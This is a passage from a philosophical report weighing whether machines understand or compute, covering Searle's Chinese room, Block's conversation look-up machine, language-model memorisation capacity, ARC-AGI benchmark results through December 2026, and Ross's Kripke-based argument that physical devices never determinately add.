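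The disagreement is therefore about *which* powers of the brain matter. Searle regards this as a question for science. Churchland and Churchland point out that a thinking machine surely doesn't need all of them, since they include smelling bad when the brain rots. They describe chips, developed by Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology, that respond to light much as a cat's retina does without using any of its chemicals. So nerve tissue has some functions that don't depend on its chemistry. But a retina understands nothing, so the chips don't show that understanding is also independent of chemistry. Other critics explore the question by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons with artificial ones.

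### Simulating and duplicating

Searle doubts that a simulated brain would understand anything, and his best-known reason is a comparison with other simulations. Nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a rainstorm, and a simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza. Searle says that people who expect a simulation of understanding to understand are confusing simulation with "duplication", his word for actually producing the process.

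The distinction is sound, but it doesn't tell us which side understanding falls on. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives sums as useful as the calculator's, and a program that simulates a chess player can beat a real opponent. The material is essential to rain, whereas only the moves matter in chess. Searle thinks understanding is like rain, and he says it is a biological product, as milk is. (He would also deny that a calculator knows what its numbers mean, and Ross denies that it even adds.) Functionalists think understanding is more like chess, and the rainstorm example illustrates Searle's view without giving an argument for it.

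If Searle is right, running a perfect emulation of someone's brain would not by itself produce a mind. This does not mean that a copied brain could never think. Searle allows that engineers might one day build a thinking machine from silicon chips, provided the chips have the relevant causal powers and don't merely run a program. He also says that the Chinese room does not refute the idea that present-day computers might give off consciousness as they give off heat, though he dismisses that idea as unscientific.

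### Searle's charge of dualism

Searle was not a dualist. He thought brain processes cause understanding just as they cause thirst, which certain nerve cells produce in response to a hormone. He wrote that "only a machine could think", because he counted the brain as a machine. He also thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry.

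Searle accused his opponents of being the real dualists. According to strong AI, the same program could run on an electronic computer or on one of Descartes's immaterial minds. He argued that anyone who identifies the mind with the program must therefore think the mind has no essential connection with the brain. He found it ironic that books on artificial intelligence so often attacked dualism.

Searle admits that this isn't dualism in Descartes's sense. A functionalist can hold that every mind is physical. People can tie the same knot in rope or wire, but that doesn't make knots immaterial. The accusation of dualism is fairer when aimed at people who talk about uploading as though the mind were a thing that could leave the brain and travel to a computer.

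### What an immaterialist can borrow

An immaterialist can use Searle's argument to support the claim that machines only imitate thought. Adler called a machine's conversation a counterfeit but didn't explain how a perfect counterfeit was possible. The Chinese room is an attempt to explain how. If the argument works, a program's answers won't show that it understands them, however much they improve.

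Searle's argument does not support the claim that intellect is immaterial. Even if no program is enough for understanding, something else physical might be, and Searle thinks the brain's biology is. An immaterialist has to extend the argument to neurons by saying that nerve signals have no more meaning in themselves than squiggles on paper. This is a natural extension, since Searle treats it as a fact that the brain's chemistry produces meaning but never explains how. An immaterialist can reply that we know only that human understanding *depends* on the brain, which Aquinas already accepted.

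But the extended argument drops Searle's contrast between brains and computers, and it faces the same objection as the Chinese room argument. The fact that no nerve cell understands English doesn't show that a whole brain or a living person can't.

Searle's remark about Descartes raises a further difficulty for immaterialists. An immaterial spirit that followed the rule book would understand no more Chinese than the water pipes do. If immaterialists are right, the man in the room already has an immaterial intellect, yet he still doesn't know what the symbols mean. They can reply that his intellect at least enables him to understand the English rules, and to learn Chinese if someone teaches him. That is true, but they then need a separate argument that nothing physical could have these abilities, which the Chinese room doesn't provide.

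Searle's subject is also broader than intellect, since he thinks dogs have thoughts. A follower of Aquinas could accept that a machine understands as much as a dog does and still deny that it has any general concepts.

### Do language models mean what they write?

Philosophers are now having a similar argument about language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them.

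Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that what she said is false, although her listeners would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true. So her intention helps to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. A "boot" can be part of a car in British English but is only footwear in Canadian English, and no sound or mark has a meaning apart from some convention. They argue that the speaker's intention is needed to determine which convention applies.

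One objection is that a model's words can borrow their meanings from the people whose writing it learned from, just as someone can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people sometimes borrow meanings. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat and repeats it without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment, her words mean whatever the speaker intended. But a model has learned from millions of people who used "bat" in both senses, so it is hard to say whose intention would determine what its words mean.

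Their claim that models lack the necessary intentions is more doubtful. One reason they give is that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things that words refer to. Many recent models also learn from images, though Searle would say that these are only more symbols. A model also represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it adjusts according to the earlier words, so "bat" gets one list after a sentence about caves and another after a sentence about cricket. These numbers could determine which meaning applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that intending to communicate involves more than this, including some expectation that the audience will understand.

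Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite view. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that a system that can do such things also has beliefs and desires. Many sceptics say that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a Van Gogh is just pigment in oil, which is an accurate description but doesn't show that the painting is nothing more.

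This is a good answer to people who only describe how a model works. Searle goes further by offering a case in which the whole program is running and, he claims, nothing understands. He would also reject the opening observation, since people outside the room would say that whoever was inside understood their questions. Cappelen and Dever therefore still need something like the reply that the whole system understands.

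In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein propose looking inside language models instead. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation: internal states should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

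Their main example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without ever describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. To find out how, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

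Suppose the man in the room ran this model by hand. He would see only meaningless marks and long calculations, but his scratch paper would contain a record of the board. Searle could say that it is a record only for the researchers who know how to read it. But while the man could decide to treat Chinese symbols as chess moves, the researchers don't have that freedom, because their reading has to match the actual board in games that weren't used to train the probe. This makes it harder to argue that a program's symbols could equally well stand for anything.

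It doesn't follow that anything understands Othello. A thermometer carries information about the temperature but understands nothing, and even Goldstein and Levinstein don't think internal representations are enough for beliefs and desires. They think a system must also be disposed to act consistently enough to count as pursuing goals. They find some signs of this in how language models play games, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Since an intention is a plan to achieve something, they also leave open whether models can have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models lack.

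## Block: a machine that looks up every reply

The Othello model's internal record of the board is interesting because a machine could in principle play well without one, using only a list of every possible game with a good next move at each point. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that holds conversations this way. He wanted to refute the idea that anything able to converse sensibly must be able to think.

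### The list of conversations

Block first improves the idea he wants to refute. Turing's test relies on human judges, but a program as simple as ELIZA can fool them, and they might reject a genuine thinker because it sounds like a machine. So Block leaves out the judges and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, which is close to what "intellect" means in this report.

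Block says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, gives no sensible replies but could give them in other circumstances. People who feel no pain can act as though they did, but it is harder to imagine how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

Block's machine is meant to do that. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's remarks are sensible. To make those remarks convincing, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say if she were answering questions by teletype.

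The machine then works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Suppose the interrogator asks whether Aunt Bertha likes gardening, and the machine prints that her knees are too bad for it now. Every conversation it can still choose from contains that remark, and the programmers made each one sensible as a whole, so the machine won't later print that she ran a marathon this morning. Its only record of her knees is the conversation itself.

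Adler thought that a machine with stored replies to *N* questions would fail at the next one. Block's machine would not, because its list covers every question that anyone could type in an hour, in every possible order. If the interrogator types nonsense, it prints what Aunt Bertha would say in reply.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only compares strings of letters. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he calls psychologism.

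To show that he isn't giving "intelligence" a new meaning, Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones repeats the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who discovered this would stop thinking Jones was a genius. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true.)

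A behaviourist might object that the machine isn't the one talking. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian courts Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him, and the eloquence is Cyrano's. Roxane can't tell this from the words alone. She would have to find out where they came from, and Block says we must do the same with the machine. He adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers, because it would still only match strings.

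This is an argument against behavioural tests, and Block says it isn't an argument against intelligent machines. He expects that if engineers ever build one, they will give it general ways of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a person's is even though their parents helped to produce it. He also imagines Martians who write good films and journal articles but whose minds work very differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

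Block agrees with Searle that perfect replies don't prove understanding, but he rejects Searle's claim that no program could be enough for it. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols by rules are intelligent, and that it matters whether their internal states affect one another as our mental states do. An immaterialist can borrow his conclusion about behaviour, but Block contrasts two kinds of processing, both of which could be physical.

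### A list too long for the universe

The machine is impossible in practice. A conversation of 100 words lasts less than a minute when spoken. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each atom could store one conversation, there would be room to list every conversation only up to a length of 80 words.

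Block does a similar calculation for an hour. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour might contain a hundred such sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings.

He suggests two ways to reduce the number of possibilities, though neither reduces it nearly enough. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree with a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities. That would reduce 10¹⁵⁰⁰ to about 10⁷⁵⁰. They could also restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. That would reduce the number of 100-word strings from 10⁴⁷⁰ to about 10²⁹³.

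Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, in reply to the reasonable objection that we can learn little about intelligence from a machine nobody could build. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, whatever the laws of physics were. The actual laws rule out the machine because they limit how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole list of replies might fit inside a head-sized machine, and human psychology could be just as it is now.

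Block's example is a good reply to people who define intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one to people who say only that sensible conversation is strong *evidence* of thought. In the actual universe, nothing can get through a long and varied conversation by looking up every reply, so anything that succeeds must be producing its replies some other way.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed building this into the definition, defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that multiplies at every step. Block answers that Dennett then accepts psychologism, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside. He adds that human thinking may only postpone the point at which such searches become unmanageable.

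Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last, because an interrogator who kept going would eventually reach the end of the list. Block replies that people don't go on for ever either, and nobody could pass a 500-year test. His critic can say that people stop only because they tire, forget and die, and that with unlimited memory their way of producing replies would keep working. Block readily concedes this, because it explains the difference by what goes on inside people, which a behaviourist definition can't mention.

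Arithmetic shows the same difference between a list and a method. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would need about 10²⁰ entries and still wouldn't cover eleven-digit numbers, while the two-state adder works for numbers of any length.

### How much a language model stores

Unlike Block's machine, the language model behind a chatbot contains no list of conversations, and it doesn't look up its answers in its training data. It calculates its reply from the text so far, using billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that engineers adjusted in training. Each calculation produces a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, and the program picks one.

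This alone doesn't show that the answers aren't stored, because weights can store text too. Many models can recite Hamlet's most famous speech, which nobody could work out from a general knowledge of English. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can hold by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only by memorising it. GPT-type models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. As the amount of training text grew, models memorised until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise and memorised less.

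The number of bits a model can memorise per parameter depends on what researchers ask it to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites an experiment with invented facts for the lower end. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Even the higher figures leave far too little room for stored conversations. At 3.6 bits per parameter, LLaMa-3.1-405B could hold about 1.5 trillion bits. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words, which leaves about a tenth of a bit for each. This estimate is rough because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. But even ten times the capacity could not store most of the training text word for word, and no plausible correction would make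 room for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. The model therefore has to rely mostly on patterns that cover many cases.

Those patterns might still be shallow, since a model could learn which Othello moves tend to follow which without keeping track of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in their Othello model by altering its internal activity so that it recorded a different position. The model then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, so it was using its record of the board to choose them. This is good evidence, but only about one small model trained on one game. Researchers can test whether larger models depend on stored answers by giving them problems that were not in their training data.

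### When the puzzles are too familiar

It is hard to find problems that are new to a model trained on much of the internet. In 2019 the French computer scientist François Chollet tried to create some with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are secret. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

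Keeping the tests secret did not entirely prevent preparation for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes an attempt by Google's Gemini 3. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, and its instructions did not mention the test or any colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material.

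The foundation also suspects that companies' models have trained, intentionally or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning. Competitors can also adapt to a secret test by taking it repeatedly. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that competitors had made about 10,000 attempts at ARC over four years, which led ARC's creators to suspect that programs had become fitted to that test.

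Changing a familiar problem can expose this kind of dependence. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, apparently because they had learned to use every number in such problems. They failed to understand the question, but they did so by applying a faulty method. They could not have been looking up the answer, because a look-up table would have had no entry for the altered problem.

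Scores on the grid puzzles have risen quickly. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a best model score of 3 per cent. The winner of that year's competition reached 24 per cent, according to ARC Prize, and the winner in December 2026 reached 91.25 per cent. Because models can practise on puzzles of the same kind, these scores are weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems than they seem.

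### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. A player might find that one key rotates a block, that the block then fits a gap, and that filling the gap ends the level. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

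*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to make the games new to everyone. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable symbols, and avoided similarities to existing video games. They also compared the games with each other, since two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. To rule out luck, they ran up to a million random moves and required that these never complete a level after the first.

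People can solve all of the games. About 500 members of the public tried them, and for each level the foundation took the median number of moves among those who finished it. A model's score depends on how many moves it takes compared with this median, so a model that solves a game by trial and error scores badly. "Humans solve 100 per cent" does not mean that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

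At the launch, no leading model reached 1 per cent. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, cites the official score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the later results that the foundation released on 4 December.

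| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

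The set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and a summary replaces the older part of a long conversation. OpenAI had complained in July that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

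So 7.8 and 99.9 per cent are not comparable, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The article also notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score. In these games, keeping track of what has happened seems to matter more than thinking longer about each move.

The Standard scores are better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter scores are at least as relevant to whether a model looks up its answers, because neither set-up supplies any solutions and human players also remember what they worked out a minute ago.

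ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. It wrote one to find its way through a maze-like game, then added others for combat and moving patrols and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools. In the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

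Unless the secret games had leaked, nobody could have written those notes in advance. A company could still have trained its model on thousands of similar games of its own, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. That would make the games more familiar and the scores less impressive, but it would not make the model a look-up table. People who have played many puzzle games also learn a new one faster. ARC Prize warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

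### Computing a reply and understanding it

An immaterialist can no longer explain what language models do by comparing them to Ross's device, which hands over an envelope with the answer already inside. The models are too small to store all the answers they would need, and they can handle games for which nobody prepared answers in advance.

This is progress by Block's standard, since he called his machine stupid for the simplicity of its processing. But he never says how much richer the processing would have to be, and admits he wishes he could. He also doubts that being complicated and behaving like a person would be enough for a machine to think. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the changes in all your neurons, and suggests that it might only be working out the results of your thinking. He only sketches an argument for this.

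Searle's objection is unaffected, because the man in the room could carry out all of GPT-6 Astra's calculations by hand without knowing that he was playing a game. Ross's objection is also unaffected, because he says that even an ordinary calculator, which works out every sum instead of looking it up, doesn't add. Almost everyone would agree that a device full of envelopes doesn't add either.

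## Ross: a machine that adds

Ross denies that a calculator adds, and he would say the same of any purely physical machine, even one that worked exactly like a brain. His argument starts from a puzzle about the word "plus" that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (You surely have, but for everyone there is some number larger than any they have dealt with, and the puzzle works just as well with that one.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should have answered 5. He suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a function that Kripke calls "quus":

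- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

All your past sums fit this suggestion. Two quus two is 4, and 52 quus 3 is 55.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that you meant plus. If you say you have often told yourself "I am adding", he asks what you meant by "adding". If you say you learned to add by pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting them all, he suggests that by "count" you meant "quount". To quount is to count, unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

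Kripke says that even an all-knowing God could not find anything in your past behaviour or experience that settles whether you meant plus or quus, so the problem isn't bad memory. He concludes, on behalf of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word.

### Ross's argument

Ross thinks this is right about machines and wrong about people. His argument, which Ramos-Díaz (2024), in *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*, calls the Kripke-Ross argument although Kripke's own conclusion was different, goes like this:

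1. Some thinking has one determinate form. Someone who adds is adding, and is not doing anything incompatible with adding.
2. No physical process has one determinate form in this sense.
3. So this thinking is not wholly physical.

A process is "determinate" if there is a fact about which function it carries out, one function and no other. The term has nothing to do with whether events have causes.

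Ross holds that a pure function is wholly present each time someone performs it. When you add eleven and eleven, you are doing something that would have given forty-four if the numbers had been twenty-two and twenty-two. The complete list of sums and answers is only "the logical tail of the comet". So a person can add eleven and eleven wrongly and get twenty-three, while someone who guesses twenty-two has not added.

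A calculator's record of a billion correct sums also fits a quus-like function whose exception lies just beyond the largest number it has handled. A billion more sums won't rule out every such function, because we can define another with a later exception. Ross suggests one that equals *x* + *y* for the first 10⁴⁰ years and *x* + *y* + 1 after that. Even infinitely many answers might not be enough, since two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. Ross adds that a machine can't do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead.

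Kripke would say there is no fact about whether the calculator is adding, whereas Ross says it is a fact that it isn't. Adding excludes quadding, so a process that fits both equally well is neither. He concludes that "the machine never adds" and only simulates adding.

A functionalist might say that addition is a pattern that gears and electronic circuits have in common. Ross agrees that addition can't be the turning of gears, or electronic machines could not add. But he thinks the pattern that gears and circuits share also fits functions incompatible with addition.

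Another objection is that falling stones seem to obey exact mathematical laws. Ross replies that real stones only approximate these laws and, more importantly, that their behaviour also fits rival laws that give different results only in cases that never happen. He doesn't deny that nature contains definite structures, such as the ring of atoms in benzene. But addition is different because it isn't made of anything in particular, while a description of benzene has to mention carbon and hydrogen.

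### "We only simulate it too"

A materialist could reply that people don't really add either. Perhaps pure addition is an ideal, like a perfect triangle, and people only come close to it. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical". To deny that people add, you have to know what addition is and how it differs from what people do instead. But thinking of addition, as opposed to quaddition, already requires a thought with one determinate form, so anyone who makes the denial must have the kind of thought they say nobody can have.

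Feser defended the argument in 2013 and again in his 2024 book *Immortal Souls*. He adds that if nobody ever reasons in a valid form, the materialist's own arguments aren't valid. Materialists also appeal to natural science, which depends on mathematics and logic.

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), the philosopher Peter Dillard suggests that a materialist could accept Kripke's conclusion along with the solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein. On this solution, we can say you mean plus because you use the word in a way other speakers accept. Dillard mentions a similar idea from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought it was enough that your remarks don't provoke "bizarreness reactions" such as blank stares.

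Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that blank stares are a poor guide to whether an argument is valid. Beginning students find it bizarre to argue "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; so the sky is blue", but the argument is valid. Many people will nod at "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining", which is invalid, because the streets may be wet from washing. He adds that if the meaning of words is indeterminate, so is the meaning of a stare.

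Dillard also points out that whether one sentence follows from others doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Feser accepts this, but says the question is whether anyone's thinking ever follows the valid form. I think Feser has the stronger argument here.

A more modest materialist might say that our thoughts are definite enough to exclude quus and any other rival we can describe, but not functions that differ from addition only where nobody could ever notice. Ross's reply to the denial doesn't clearly rule this out, because it shows only that people can distinguish addition from rivals they have in mind. He could answer that "the sum of *any* two numbers" is itself a definite thought, and that anyone who thinks it excludes every exception at once.

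Most materialists can accept that people add and that our thoughts are determinate. They can say that something physical makes those thoughts determinate, so the dispute is over Ross's second premise.

### An adder that gives 44

An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two binary numbers of eight digits each and produces a third. The largest number it can handle is 11111111, or 255. If you give it 200 (11001000) and 100 (01100100), the sum should be 300, or 100101100. That has nine digits, so the circuit drops the first one and gives 00101100, which is 44.

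When an eight-bit adder outputs 44 for 200 + 100, you could say that it has added incorrectly, or that it has added correctly on a clock with 256 hours, where 100 hours after 200 o'clock is 44 o'clock. Programmers often use the same circuit for negative numbers by counting the leftmost digit as −128 instead of 128. The first input is then −56, and −56 + 100 is 44.

In most circuits a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, but engineers can reverse this convention so that the same voltages stand for different numbers.

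| How we read the voltages | Inputs | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary whole numbers | 200 and 100 | 44 | Wrong sum |
| Hours on a 256-hour clock | 200 and 100 | 44 | Right |
| Numbers from −128 to 127 | −56 and 100 | 44 | Right sum |
| High and low reversed | 55 and 155 | 211 | One more than the sum |

The circuit has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. It gives the wrong answer for 32,640 of them if it is a device for adding ordinary whole numbers, but for none if it is a device for clock arithmetic. Nothing in the silicon determines which it is, and we would normally ask what its makers or users want it for. If they want it to count the cars in a car park that holds 300, for example, it will count badly.

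This supports Ross, but physical facts about the circuit still narrow down what it computes. Given a way of reading the voltages, the circuit doesn't compute quus. Computing quus would require a part that responds differently to inputs of 57 and above, and an engineer can check that the circuit has no such part.

### What the wiring settles

Dillard objected in 2011 that Ross had shown only that we can't *know* from the physical evidence which function a process carries out. There might still be a physical fact about it. Robert Oerter, a physicist who criticised the argument in a series of blog posts beginning with *Against Physicalism* (2013), at first made a similar objection. (Oerter also wrote that if Ross were right, he would have solved one of the great debates in philosophy.)

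This is a good objection to the argument from outputs. Ross says that two functions may differ only in what a machine *would* have done in other circumstances. But the machine's wiring and the laws of physics determine what it would have done, not the person describing it, even for sums nobody will ever try. The two-state adder's eight rules cover every sum, and an engineer who wanted it to quadd would have to add parts.

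Feser answers with Kripke's point about breakdowns. Suppose a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57 because a wire has burnt out. It has malfunctioned if it was adding, but worked perfectly if it was quadding. From a complete physical description, including the burnt wire, we could predict the 5 but not determine whether it was a mistake.

Dillard offered logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build adders, as physical things with a determinate function, since an and-gate clearly differs from an or-gate. An and-gate gives a 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an or-gate gives a 1 if at least one is. Feser gives the same reply here, that a supposed and-gate might be a faulty gate of another kind. He could have made a stronger point, because even a working and-gate becomes an or-gate if we swap which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0.

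So physics determines what a machine will do, but not which of its outputs are mistakes or what those outputs stand for. This claim is narrower than Ross's claim that the physical is "formally vague", but it may be enough for his argument, because every real calculator eventually breaks, and a function that includes all its breakdowns isn't addition.

A materialist might say that a calculator adds if it *would* give the right sums as long as nothing went wrong. Kripke considered a similar answer for people and objected that some people are disposed to forget to carry, and that nobody is disposed to add two numbers too long to read in a lifetime. If we set aside these mistakes and limitations, we already assume which function people are trying to carry out.

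In mitosis, a cell produces two nuclei with the same chromosomes. Dillard (2014), in *Ross revisited*, imagines "schmitosis", which is exactly like mitosis up to some enormous number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both, yet cells undergo mitosis rather than schmitosis, and mitosis is physical.

Feser replies that mitosis has no meaning, whereas Ross's argument is about thoughts with a determinate meaning. That is true of Feser's version, but Ross claims that *no* physical process is determinate among incompatible functions, and he applies this to falling stones, which have no meaning either. If cells determinately undergo mitosis, a process can be of one definite kind even when a bizarre rival description also fits it. Ross would then have to treat mitosis as he treats benzene, as a structure of particular materials, and defend his premise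 only for abstract functions such as adding.

### Hearts, hoverflies and natural properties

We have hearts only because they pumped blood in our ancestors, so a heart that flutters is failing to do what hearts are for, even if nobody designed it. In 1990 the American philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea to answer Kripke. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. His flights also fit a rule with an absurd exception for some angle that no hoverfly has ever met. Millikan argues that he is supposed to follow the rule without the exception, because that rule explains his ancestors' success in finding mates, and that he can fail to follow it.

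Feser's reply uses an example from Hilary Putnam. Suppose a brain state evolved in dogs because it helped them get meat. A dog is just as satisfied with vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat. A dog that eats this has made a mistake if the state evolved to detect meat, but not if it evolved to detect edible things with a certain smell and taste. Putnam sees no fact that decides between the two descriptions.

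This is a serious problem for theories that explain concepts by evolution, but it is less serious when the choice is between plus and quus. The dog's brain state could plausibly be detecting either meat or things that taste like meat, whereas quus's exception, which begins at some number nobody has ever used, explains nothing. However, people didn't evolve to add large numbers, so Millikan's account has to explain how learning can give someone a new purpose, such as adding, without assuming that they already grasp it.

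Feser can't object to purposes in nature as such, since he is an Aristotelian and believes that organs and even chemicals have them. Dillard used this against Ross, pointing out that a match has a determinate tendency to produce flame. Feser answers that a tendency can point towards a range of things without picking out one, as a vague word does.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, suggested a different solution, based on the idea that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Being green, for example, is more natural than being "grue" (Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards), because grue things need not resemble each other. On Lewis's view, what people mean depends both on how they use their words and on how natural the possible meanings are. Plus and quus fit your past sums equally well, but quus has an arbitrary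 break at 57, so you mean plus.

The same approach works sensibly for the 8-bit adder. Ordinary addition is arguably more natural than arithmetic on a 256-hour clock, but it doesn't match the circuit's output for nearly half the inputs, so clock arithmetic is the better interpretation. Ross could object that Lewis has shown only which interpretation is best, not which function the circuit really performs. Lewis would reply that, for meaning, an interpretation is right just because it is the best one. I find this the most promising physicalist answer to the puzzle, though it requires an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers doubt exists.

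Brian Leftow, a philosopher of religion, suggested that the brain and its surroundings might together determine what someone is thinking. Feser's reply, which he applies to any appeal to facts outside the head, compares the brain and everything around it to the parts of one large machine and asks again whether its next output is correct or a malfunction. This works if we have only added more physical facts of the same sort, but not against Millikan or Lewis, because each offers an account of what makes an output a mistake. Feser needs to show that those accounts are wrong.

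### Does it help to be immaterial?

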